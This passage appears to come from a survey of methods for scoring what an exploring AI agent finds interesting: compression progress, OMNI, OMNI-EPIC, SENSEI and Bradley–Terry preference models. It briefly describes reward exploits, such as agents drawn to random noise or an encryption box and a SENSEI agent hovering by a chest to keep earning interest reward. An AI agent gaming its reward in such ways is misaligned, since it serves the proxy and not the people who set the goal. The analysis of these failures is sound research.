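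### Rewarding bits saved by learning

The measures so far do not depend on what the agent already knows. An agent that predicts what it will see next can instead look for whatever it predicts badly. If it gives an event probability p and the event happens, its error is −log₂ p bits, the quantity Kidd and colleagues used for the infants. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recalls that his first curious agents, in 1990, earned more reward for larger errors. He had optimistically assumed that they would improve wherever their errors were large.

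An agent rewarded for its prediction errors soon stops earning reward in the dark, but it will earn reward forever from a screen of random noise because it can never learn to predict the next pattern of dots.

Schmidhuber therefore proposes rewarding the improvement instead of the error. The agent stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to describe the whole record in fewer bits. If L(t) is the length of its best description at time t, then

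compression progress = L(t − 1) − L(t)

Suppose a robot has 1,000 bits of data on when a kitchen tap drips. It notices that the drips usually come in threes and shortens the record to 700 bits, with 60 bits for the rule and 640 for everything the rule leaves out. Later it refines the rule, and the total falls to 690 bits.

| What the robot studies | Bits before | Bits after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
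| Tap, first hour | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Tap, second hour | 700 | 690 | 10 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Darkness | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for large errors would choose the noise, while one rewarded for progress would watch the tap for an hour and then look for something else. The compressed size has to include the 60 bits for the rule, because otherwise the robot could store all 1,000 bits of noise in a "rule" and appear to have compressed them to nothing.

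In this formula, as in the psychologists' accounts, interest depends on what a person already knows. Schmidhuber notes that Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tends to appeal more to people who have learned how it works. He therefore sees no need for a fixed ideal mix of the expected and the unexpected.

Much of his evidence is anecdotal, such as the grin he noticed in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. He also cites work by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who measured how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. This related measure did better than certain earlier approaches at explaining some patterns in where people look. But data on where people look can give only limited support to a theory that is also meant to cover jokes, music and physics.

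The formula fails on a box that encrypts a million ones and then reveals the key. The encrypted stream looks random, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. When the key appears, a few hundred bits are enough, and the agent is rewarded for almost a million bits of progress. The box can repeat this every minute with a new key. The agent may know that the message will be all ones, but it can't predict the encrypted stream without the key, so the reward doesn't wear off. A person would probably lose interest after the second key. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a case like this after a talk Schmidhuber gave in 2009.

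*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits Rayhawk with the general point that not everything interesting by this definition is interesting to people. It adds that people like rewards to arrive in an order that keeps them from being satisfied too soon. For example, few readers would finish a detective story that named the murderer on page ten, even though it might teach them just as much in total.

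### Predicting the next discovery

Compression progress also has a practical drawback, because the agent learns the score only after doing the work. The robot has to watch the tap for an hour to find out that it scores 300 bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore redefine interest as the progress an agent can expect if it continues, and ask whether past progress helps to predict it.

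They imagine joining a new object to everything the agent already knows and looking for ever shorter descriptions of the whole. As the agent spends more effort, the length of the best description stays level for a while, then drops when the agent discovers a pattern. They prove that, under two of the three assumptions they study, the chance of another drop depends mainly on how long the agent has gone without one. If m is the effort at which the last drop came and t is the effort so far, then

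chance of another drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

apart from a correction term. Three more units without a discovery make another one 8 times less likely, and ten more units make it about 1,000 times less likely. The size of the earlier drops hardly matters. On this theory, a record that shrank by 10 bits just now is a better bet than one that shrank by 300 bits long ago, although many existing agents go by the size of their latest progress.

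The theory converts effort into running time with the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before stopping. A unit of effort therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. The Busy Beaver function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theorem are physically impossible.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three very simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in a system that rewrites strings of letters, 34 million in one that updates a row of cells, and 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. They stopped any program still running after 100,000 steps. When several programs produced the same output, they could see how its shortest description shrank as they allowed more running time. In all three systems, the longer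 the description had gone without shrinking, the less it went on to shrink, on average.

How much progress to expect depends heavily on which objects are likely in the first place. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions, which they explain with a monkey at a keyboard:

- *Length prior:* the monkey types the object itself, so shorter objects are more likely.
- *Algorithmic prior:* the monkey types a program that produces the object, so objects with short programs are more likely.
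- *Speed prior:* the monkey types a time limit and then a program, so objects that take long to compute are less likely.

Under the length prior, another discovery shortens the description by only about 2 bits. Under the algorithmic prior, it saves about half the gap between the current length of the description and the effort so far. If that gap is 100 bits, another discovery is about 99 times as likely as under the length prior, and the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large. Under the speed prior, the theory predicts almost no further progress, because a better description would probably have been found already. The experiments showed more progress under this prior than the theory predicts, especially with the row of cells.

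An agent that knows its mathematics library is full of deep proofs has more reason to expect discoveries than one that knows it is reading noise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat such knowledge as a different assumption about which objects are likely. They also suspect that in areas such as biology and the weather, a long history of discoveries is a sign of more to come. Their theorems, however, deal mainly with the latest discovery, and they have not yet worked out which assumption would describe a world where the longer history matters.

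Mathematicians can become more interested in a problem even as its score under the formula falls. Gangloff notes that a conjecture often attracts attention only after it has resisted attempts for years. Those failures may make a solution less likely, but they can also make mathematicians value one more. An agent choosing between problems needs to consider both the chance of a solution and its value, and expected compression progress leaves out its value to anyone else.

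Herrmann and Schmidhuber would not see this as a defect. They argue that machines and humans may learn most from different things, and *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), an earlier version of their argument, calls for moving beyond filtering by humans. Under their definition, what is interesting depends on the machine's own learning. Even if the formula predicted that learning perfectly, a household robot following it could study dripping taps when the family needs dinner.

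### Letting the observer decide

Hughes and colleagues leave the choice of judge open by writing an observer into their definition of open-endedness. The observer watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what will come. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

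- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability:* for every T, and for all t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that, whatever the observer has seen so far, there is always a later item that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more items makes the later ones easier to predict.

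Two examples show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. A television that shows only random noise fails the novelty condition, because an observer gradually learns how often each kind of dot appears and after that sees nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, randomly chosen kind of noise, the observer keeps seeing new things, but the learnability condition fails because earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

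Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. The designs would be new to a mouse, but it could not learn from them, and an alien that knows everything about flight would find nothing new in them. The system could be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering.

Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period. Forgetting matters too, because people reading ever harder Wikipedia articles would eventually forget earlier ones they needed, and the later articles would stop getting easier to predict.

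The learnability condition is very strict if taken literally, because every additional item has to help with all the later ones. A single item that taught the observer nothing would disqualify the system. Most human careers would fail this test, so a practical version would have to allow occasional items that teach the observer nothing.

The definition is still subjective, because the observer chooses ℓ and so decides which errors count. Suppose a robot lays out cutlery according to a rule that becomes more intricate every week but always builds on the previous week's rule. Two observers could apply the definition correctly and still disagree, since one who tries to predict the position of every fork could find the robot open-ended, while one who only tries to predict which meal will be served would find no novelty.

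Hughes and colleagues accept this, saying that the interesting features of a thing are the ones the observer decides are useful to learn about. They regard humans as the most important observers for AI research, but humans differ, as the household and museum examples show. The formula usefully makes the choice of observer explicit, but the builder still has to choose one.

### Programs that invent mathematics

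Interest should be easier to write as a formula in mathematics than in a kitchen, because a program can examine every definition and proof exactly. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that developed concepts in elementary set theory and number theory using 243 rules of thumb. Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh surveyed AM and later discovery programs in *On the Notion of Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Discovery* (2000). They found that the programs' measures of interest shared a few basic ideas, such as whether a conjecture was plausible, new, surprising or widely applicable.

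Colton and his colleagues used several such measures in their program, HR. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt some of them and compared them with formulas written by a language model. In one experiment, a program started with basic arithmetic and had 60 seconds to build new concepts and conjectures, with a formula guiding its choices. The researchers counted how many of 180 items from an introductory number theory textbook it rediscovered.

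| What guided the program | How it works | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no formula | 4.4 |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of inputs and outputs | 4.9 |
| Applicability | examples ÷ (examples + non-examples) | 5.7 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ number of steps used to build the concept | 8.6 |
| Five HR measures together | equally weighted sum | 5.9 |
| FunSearch | best formula after repeated rewriting | 22.4 |
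| EvoAbstract | the same, with a library of reusable parts | 24.0 |

Among the numbers from 1 to 100, "even" has an applicability of 0.50, "prime" has 0.25, and "equal to itself" has 1. Comprehensibility did best of the HR measures because it kept the program close to simple ideas, but that also meant it could not lead the program to more complicated ones. An equal mix of the measures did worse than comprehensibility alone.

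In FunSearch and EvoAbstract, a language model writes a formula as a short computer program, the researchers' system tests it, and the model then writes new versions of the most successful ones. EvoAbstract also saves useful parts for later formulas. It had a slightly better average than FunSearch when starting from basic arithmetic, though the results varied widely between runs, and it did worse from the other two starting points. The program reached addition, multiplication and divisibility when it began with only zero, the next-number function and equality, and it reached prime numbers when it began with basic arithmetic.

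The learned formulas were much better than the hand-written ones at finding what the textbook contains. But the system selected them by testing them on the same 180 items, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would do as well on another list. They also depended on human labels, since people had chosen what to put in the textbook. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that even their best formulas could overrate things that people find dull. One gave too much weight to equality, which is essential at the beginning, and the program then produced many redundant or empty statements.

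More recent systems often measure interest with a single number, such as the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement. Gangloff gives counterexamples to such measures. A routine calculation can need a long proof for a short statement, but Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. Novelty is also an unreliable measure, because a dull generalisation is new, and a reformulation that adds no new fact can be very valuable if it shortens many other proofs. Gangloff's own weighted sum of features did better than any single feature, but he had to fit the weights to mathematicians' choices.

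### Checking a formula against people

A fixed formula is useful to a builder because it needs no new human labels, which matters when an agent proposes a million tasks, and because it scores the last task by the same rule as the first. Outsiders can also read it and check it for mistakes more thoroughly than they could inspect a panel of judges. Yudkowsky found the encrypting box without running an experiment, and Tsoukalas and colleagues could inspect their best formulas to see which features they rewarded.

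Reading a formula can reveal an obvious mistake, but it can't show how often people agree with the scores. File size measures the swirls in a cup, not anyone's interest in them, and nobody watched the billions of Brainfuck programs. In 2008, Schmidhuber proposed a suitable experiment in which people would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it. Researchers could then see whether the reward was greatest when the predictions improved fastest. A builder could similarly ask the family which task in each of fifty pairs is more interesting, then check how often the formula scores that task higher.

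The builder wanted a formula to predict what people would find worth exploring, so the family's boredom counts as evidence against it. Someone could avoid this test by defining interest as compression progress, but the word would then no longer refer to anything the family feels, and the builder would have no reason to trust the formula's predictions about people.

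## Using a language model to choose what to explore

People have written far more about slicing potatoes than about moving a fork two centimetres to the left. A language model trained on that writing might therefore predict which task a family would find more interesting, without the builder needing a formula or a panel of judges. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI on this idea, arguing that people naturally write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on enough text has learned their notions of interest.

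### From success rates to practice time

OMNI begins with learning progress, the gap between a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success on each task. The program first corrects each success rate for luck. If an agent acting at random succeeds a fraction r of the time, and the trained agent succeeds a fraction s of the time, the corrected rate is

(s − r) ÷ (1 − r)

so an agent that does no better than chance scores 0. It then updates the averages:

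new recent average = 0.1 × corrected rate + 0.9 × old recent average

new slow average = 0.1 × new recent average + 0.9 × old slow average

Suppose a robot has always failed to open the fridge, as a random agent does, and then succeeds in half of its attempts. The recent average rises from 0 to 5%, while the slow average rises only to 0.5%.

Before comparing the averages, the program applies a function f that stretches the differences between low success rates:

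f(p) = 0.9p ÷ (p + 0.1 × (1 − 2p))

learning progress = |f(recent average) − f(slow average)|

A gap between 10% and 20% gives a score of 0.19, but a gap between 80% and 90% gives only 0.015, so early successes on a hard task count about 13 times as much as the last improvements on an easy one. The program converts these scores into sampling weights, which determine how often the agent practises each task.

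### Removing the boring tasks

The program next sorts the tasks into an interesting group and a boring group. It automatically puts the task the agent does best, which in a game might be "collect wood", in the interesting group. It then gives the language model a list of the interesting tasks so far, described as things the agent can do well, and a list of every unsorted task, and prompts it to identify which unsorted tasks are interesting. If the model classifies "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring, they go into the boring group. The program then adds the unsorted task with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", to the interesting group and prompts the model again, repeating this until every task is sorted.

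Finally, the program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and divides all the weights by their new total, so that they add up to 1. Here is the calculation for three household tasks:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Model's judgement | Weight after multiplying | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice the potato | 0.3 | interesting | 0.3 | 74.89% |
| Swap two forks | 0.6 | boring | 0.0006 | 0.15% |
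| Open the fridge | 0.1 | interesting | 0.1 | 24.96% |

The new total is 0.4006, so the potato's share is 0.3 ÷ 0.4006, or about 75%. Swapping forks falls from 60% of the robot's practice to about one attempt in 670. The robot still practises slicing three times as often as opening the fridge.

The multiplier applies to each boring task separately, so if there are enough of them, they can still take up most of the practice. If 40,319 arrangements of cutlery each showed as much learning progress as slicing the potato, together they would get about 40 times as much practice.

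Zhang and colleagues used a different version for the simulated kitchen, where the supply of tasks is infinite. OpenAI's GPT-4 receives a list of the tasks the agent does well and those it has tried and failed, then proposes three new ones and writes code to check whether the agent has completed them. The system divides the agent's practice time among the proposed tasks according to learning progress. GPT-4's estimates of difficulty were not always reliable. In one example, it suggested picking up a knife when the agent could not yet pick up an apple.

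### What the agents learned

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. Zhang and colleagues selected 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated these with larger quantities, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 impossible tasks that the agent always failed. An agent choosing tasks at random would waste about 91% of its attempts on the impossible ones.

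They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where the agent follows instructions such as "pick up some object, then open some door". The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time, or at least 60% in the kitchen.

| World | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
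| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen, unlimited tasks | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Although the kitchen result looks the most impressive, it provides the least evidence about the role of interest. The two comparison agents received randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten states in a row and were mostly too hard. GPT-4 was asked for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, so much of its advantage may come from proposing easier ones. Each agent was also tested only on tasks from its own training. A better control would have had GPT-4 propose learnable tasks without asking it to make them interesting.

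### An oracle made by the researchers

To test the language model's judgements, Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with what they call an oracle. For Crafter, this was a hand-made rule that gave their 15 interesting tasks full weight and multiplied the weight of every other task by 0.001. Agents trained with the oracle did about as well as agents trained with OMNI. Only one comparison across Crafter and BabyAI showed a statistically significant difference.

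The researchers supplied the oracle's answers, so this near-tie shows only that the language model's judgments matched theirs. They are sensible judges of a simple game, and most players would probably agree that collecting a seventh piece of wood is dull.

The prompt also revealed much of the answer. For Crafter, it included three worked examples for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. In each, the only tasks marked uninteresting were the one the agent had already mastered and the same task in other quantities. The researchers had used the same rule to create the 90 boring tasks. GPT-3 may have learned in training that repetition is dull, but this experiment can't show whether it used that knowledge or copied the pattern in the examples.

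Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a much simpler program that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and treated close matches to a chosen task as boring. In a shorter version of the Crafter experiment, this program did as well as GPT-3.

The simpler program fell behind when the researchers added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". These have new descriptions but teach little to an agent that can already do both parts. OMNI learned 96 tasks here, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. This result is better evidence for using a language model, because recognising that a compound task is uninteresting takes some reasoning about what the agent already knows.

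All of these boring tasks are redundant, but a task can also be pointless without resembling anything the agent has done. For example, putting the cutlery in the toaster would be new to most robots, and the Crafter experiments don't show whether the language model would reject it as pointless.

### Learning more of the boring tasks too

OMNI's agents learned about 68 of the 82 tasks, while agents using learning progress alone learned about 46, even though OMNI gave the boring tasks a thousandth of their usual weight. These totals include both boring and interesting tasks, so OMNI's advantage here doesn't depend on agreeing with the researchers about which 15 tasks were interesting.

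The likely explanation is that learning the 15 tasks helps an agent learn other tasks. In Crafter, players need wood to make a table and a table to make a pickaxe, and an agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood can usually learn to collect several. Practising "collect 7 wood" improves fewer other skills. The result therefore shows that the language model chose good training tasks, at least in a game where skills build on one another, but not that people would find those tasks interesting, since dull exercises can also be good training.

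This total can also reveal mistakes in the model's judgements. In another version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues added synonymous tasks, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 called the synonyms boring, as most English speakers would, but the agent didn't know English and had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI's advantage, counted across the whole list, almost disappeared. Its agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent didn't understand synonyms, OMNI's total rose to 393.

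The oracle labelled these synonyms interesting because practising them helped the agent, though a person watching would still find "gather wood" dull. The meaning of "interesting" had therefore changed from what people would like to see explored to what this agent needed to practise. GPT-3's first answer was arguably the better judgement of human interest.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that language models have worked in practice as judges of what is interesting. But they object that nobody can assume today's language models have a universal notion of interest, because people and AI systems learn differently. The synonyms support this objection. A family that wants a robot to share its taste doesn't need a universal notion, but the robot's builder still has to tell the language model what the robot can and cannot learn from.

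### Tasks written as code

OMNI chose among tasks in worlds that somebody else had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds as well. Their agent was a simulated robot that could roll forwards and backwards, turn and jump, and the system repeated these steps:

1. It picks a task from an archive of earlier attempts and retrieves similar ones, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed.
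2. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. A language model turns the description into a program that sets up the world, rewards progress and checks for success.
4. Another language model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interesting.
5. The robot practises the task, starting from the skills it learned on the most similar task it has completed.
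6. The system adds the task to the archive as a success or, after a limited number of revisions, as a failure.

The second check is useful because the model that proposes tasks sees only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task from the rest. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a scientist who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

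But the check is lenient. Under its prompt, a task is interesting if it meets any one of several conditions, such as being novel, creative, fun to watch or useful. A new arrangement of forks could pass by being novel. In one run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the check rejected only one. The proposals may have been good, or the check may have been too easy to pass.

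The archive steered the system towards tasks of suitable difficulty. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the next one had fewer obstacles. In a run where the prompt asked for interesting tasks but left out learnability, the robot learned none of them.

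### Measuring OMNI-EPIC's choices

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked the request for interesting tasks and the second check. They measured variety by placing each task on a map according to its description and code, dividing the map into squares, and counting the squares that contained a task. The full system filled more squares, but they ran each version only three times. If the two versions were equally good, all three runs of the full system would still beat all three runs of the other version by chance one time in 20.

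These runs also assumed that the robot could learn every task. One task required the robot to clear a building site by picking up bricks, scrap metal and planks and putting them in bins, but the robot cannot pick things up. In shorter runs with real training, the difference in variety was not always statistically significant.

Another measure counted tasks that were suitably difficult, that the robot eventually learned, and that a language model found interesting. The full system scored higher, as expected, because a language model had already removed tasks it found uninteresting. It also scored higher when Faldor and colleagues counted tasks whether or not the model found them interesting. As in Crafter, asking for interesting tasks led to more learning, even when a language model's opinion of what is interesting wasn't part of the measure.

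In the paper's human evaluation, fifty people watched videos of the robot and said whether it had completed the task. They agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. That is a reason for concern about the check, because a wrong verdict puts a task in the wrong part of the archive and distorts later proposals. The evaluation did not test whether people found the tasks interesting. Gangloff criticizes exploring agents in general for the same lack of evidence, since they usually rely on a proxy or a language model that nobody has shown to match what people value.

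### Choosing from pictures

OMNI needs a description of every task in words or code, but a robot at a desk usually has only a camera. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) had the language model judge images instead. An agent first explored and collected images. GPT-4 then chose the more interesting image from each of many pairs, and the researchers trained a preference model on these choices. The agent could then use that model to score new situations, including imagined ones, without querying GPT-4 again.

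The agent's reward combined this score with its uncertainty about what would happen next:

reward = interest + β × uncertainty

The value of β was small in dull situations and larger in interesting ones. The agent therefore looked for something interesting, such as a key, and then tried actions with uncertain results, such as picking it up.

Sancaktar and colleagues compared SENSEI with Plan2Explore, which rewards only uncertainty. In two dungeon games, SENSEI picked up keys and opened locked doors more often. At a simulated desk, it handled most objects more often, while Plan2Explore mostly stretched the robot's arm. The researchers counted contact with objects that the designers had put there for people's tasks, so these counts partly reflect the designers' taste. The researchers then gave the agents the goals of the dungeon games. An agent mastered the games faster if it started with what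 SENSEI had learned about how they work than if it started with Plan2Explore's knowledge or from nothing.

Without the uncertainty term, the agent got stuck. In one game, it had to find a key and use it to open a chest. It often reached the chest with the key and then hovered there, because standing by the chest earned a high interest score at every step and opening it would have ended the game. The preference model had learned to recognise an interesting situation, but the agent also needed a reason to act on it.

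### Comparing the model with a simple rule

A language model costs more to run than a simple formula, so a builder should check that it does better. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) compares the two for an agent that improves by rewriting its own instructions after failures. In one version, a language model chose which tasks the agent should learn from. In the other, a rule skipped a task for one round after three successes in a row and for three rounds after three failures in a row.

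On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the language model and the rule did about equally well. On tasks from GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the language model's choices led to an average score of 84.2 (±2.9), compared with 81.8 (±1.2) for the rule. The margins of error make the difference uncertain, but the paper offers a plausible reason for it. The automatic grader for the GitLab tasks sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same behaviour. The rule treated such a task as one the agent was beginning to learn, while the language model could read what the agent had done and detect that the grader was at fault.

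### Predicting what a task leads to

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, replaced the question of interest with a question about usefulness. Before training began, they asked a language model which tasks would help an agent to learn which others, and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. A task's priority was then roughly

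learning progress × (importance of the task + α × value of what it leads to)

where α sets how much the later benefits count. To find that value, the program follows the strongest chain from the task to each later one, multiplies the strengths along the chain, and reduces the result for every step.

Suppose the family cares only about potato soup. The model gives a strength of 0.8 to the link from holding a knife to slicing a potato, and 0.5 to the link from slicing to making soup. If each step keeps 90% of the value, holding a knife is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, and slicing a potato is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Swapping forks leads to nothing the family wants, so it is worth 0, even if the robot improves at it quickly.

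Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on 256 goals in Craftax, another game of gathering and building. In one set of experiments, a single goal mattered and the others were available for practice. The full method also gave a tenth of the agent's practice to tasks it was still failing but that the language model's predictions suggested it was ready to learn. These are the average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps:

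| Goal | Learning progress alone | With the language model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |

On a fourth goal, defeating a skeleton, the two methods ended up about equal, but the agent with the predictions learned faster. An agent that practised only the goal itself had no success on any of the four goals by the end.

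The gaps in the table exaggerate the benefit of the predictions. Only progress on the goal itself counted for the agent without predictions, so it practised all the other tasks equally often. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the comparison was fairer and the benefit smaller. An agent that could reuse learned skills as single actions averaged a success rate of 31.3% with the predictions and 25.5% without. For an agent without that ability, the predictions sped up early learning but made little difference by the end.

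The researchers also shuffled the task names in the model's predictions about which tasks help which, and some of the benefit remained. In the shuffled runs that reached the dungeon or placed a furnace, the predictions still happened to favour a real prerequisite, such as getting a wooden pickaxe.

The wood goal is a counterexample to the rule that OMNI used in Crafter. Collecting 32 pieces of wood is the kind of repetition that Zhang and colleagues labelled boring, but the agents that learned to get 64 pieces had spent much of their time practising smaller amounts. A task that would waste the time of an agent that needs variety can be the best practice available to one that needs a lot of wood.

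A builder can also check a prediction about what is useful more easily than a judgment about what is interesting. If the language model predicts that slicing potatoes will help with soup, the builder can train one robot with slicing practice and one without, then see which makes soup sooner. But the formula still needs a value for how much each task matters in itself. Pappalardo and colleagues chose those values for their experiments, and in a home the family would have to supply them.

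## Training a model of taste on human choices

The family could supply those values by choosing between tasks, and a preference model could turn their choices into scores. Unlike a language model, which has learned mostly from other people, a preference model can learn from this particular family.

### From choices to scores

Most preference models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every task x a score r(x) and predicts how often people will choose task A over task B:

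P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of people will choose A if A's score is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

Suppose 60% of owners would rather see their robot bake bread (A) and 40% would rather see it fix a radio (B). The formula matches this split when e raised to the power of the gap equals 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training finds this value by minimizing the average penalty. The penalty for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the option the person chose. With no gap, the average penalty is 0.693. It falls to its minimum of 0.673 at a gap of 0.41. At a gap of 3 it rises to 1.249, because the model gave bread a probability of about 0.95 and 40% of owners chose the radio.

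Another way to write the same formula is to give each task a positive strength s, so that the share choosing A is s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)). Bread could then have a strength of 3 and the radio a strength of 2. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses this version to rank research proposals, counting a tie as half a win for each proposal.

Adding 100 to every score would not change the model's predictions, so a score of 2 means only that people tend to choose that task over tasks with lower scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such a model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. It also warns that the choice of pairs limits what the model can learn. If every question compares a sensible task with moving a fork, the model will learn to give moving a fork a low score, but not whether this family prefers tasks involving bread to tasks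 involving radios.

A builder can check the formula's predictions. If 60% choose bread over the radio and 60% choose the radio over polishing shoes, the two score gaps add up to 0.81, so about 69% should choose bread over polishing shoes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences form a consistent order, a single score captures them, only the gap between scores matters, and it makes no difference who is choosing. Real choices often violate these assumptions.

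### What pooling hides

A gap of 0.41 is a fair record of a divided vote, but an agent that maximises the score will ignore the division. An hour spent on the radio always scores 0.41 less than an hour of baking, so the robot only bakes bread, and the 40% who preferred the radio get nothing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the same point with a split of 51% to 49%, where the gap is only 0.04 but the best strategy is still to follow the majority every time. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a preference model on people's choices and then train an AI system to score well on it.

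Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to add a bonus for variety. If p is the share of time the robot spends on bread, it would maximise

0.41 × p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Baking all day earns 0.41, while a 60/40 split earns 0.92, the highest possible total. The robot's time then matches the owners' votes.

This works for bread and radios, but not for an agent with a huge supply of dull tasks. Suppose 95% of owners would choose slicing the potato over any given arrangement of cutlery. The odds are 19 to 1, so the robot would spend 19 times as long on the potato as on each arrangement. With 40,319 arrangements to try, it would spend about 0.05% of its time on the potato.

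Pooling also hides who chose what. The 60/40 split could come from 60 owners who always want bread and 40 who always want the radio, or from 100 owners who would each pick bread six times out of ten. The first group needs two kinds of robot, while the second would be fairly happy with either task. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that when choices are no longer linked to the people who made them, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same data. A builder can avoid this loss by storing an anonymous label for the person with each choice.

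The pooled scores can even put two tasks in the wrong order. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that standard preference learning combines people's choices by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their average position. In the science museum, 55 of the 100 visitors prefer the sums-of-squares problem to the dominoes problem, but dominoes does better against cake-cutting than squares does. If every visitor judged all three pairs, the fitted model would score dominoes above squares and predict that 53% of visitors prefer dominoes, when only 45% do.

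The order would change if the museum asked mostly about dominoes and squares. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the builder asks about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each item, so that a wide range signals disagreement to the builder. Halpern and colleagues instead train several models, aiming for the share that score one item above another to match the share of people who prefer it. With five equally weighted models, three would score bread higher and two the radio. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 ÷ the error the builder will accept. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximate method that adds one model at a time.

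The robot could then follow each of the five models in turn. Unlike with the bonus for variety, it would spend no time on tasks that all five rank low, so it would leave the cutlery in the drawer. This method requires several people to judge the same pair, because a single answer can't show how people disagree.

### Asking again while the agent explores

However the builder combines people's choices, they cover only the tasks that people could imagine when they made them. Zhang and colleagues propose continuing to collect choices, an approach they call open-endedness with human feedback. The builder would start with a language model that already has a rough idea of what people find interesting, let the agent explore with it, ask people to evaluate the model's judgements, and train it further on their answers, repeating the process as often as necessary.

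Their main reason is Goodhart's law. They expect any model of interest to show faults once an agent optimises against it, and new human feedback could correct those faults as they appear. Feedback could also improve the model on skills it originally handled poorly, or adapt it to one field. If the robot began putting cutlery in the toaster because the model rated this as novel, the family could reject the task that evening, and the builder could retrain the model before the next day.

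Zhang and colleagues did not test this proposal, and it leaves open how much judging people would have to do. On Picbreeder, people had to make every selection. A trained model can apply one choice to many similar tasks, but a robot may still propose a thousand tasks a day to a family willing to judge twenty. Most of the twenty should probably be tasks the robot is about to spend a lot of time on. A few should be tasks the model rejected, since otherwise nobody would discover that it had wrongly ruled out a task such as radio repair.

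### Learning what counts as different

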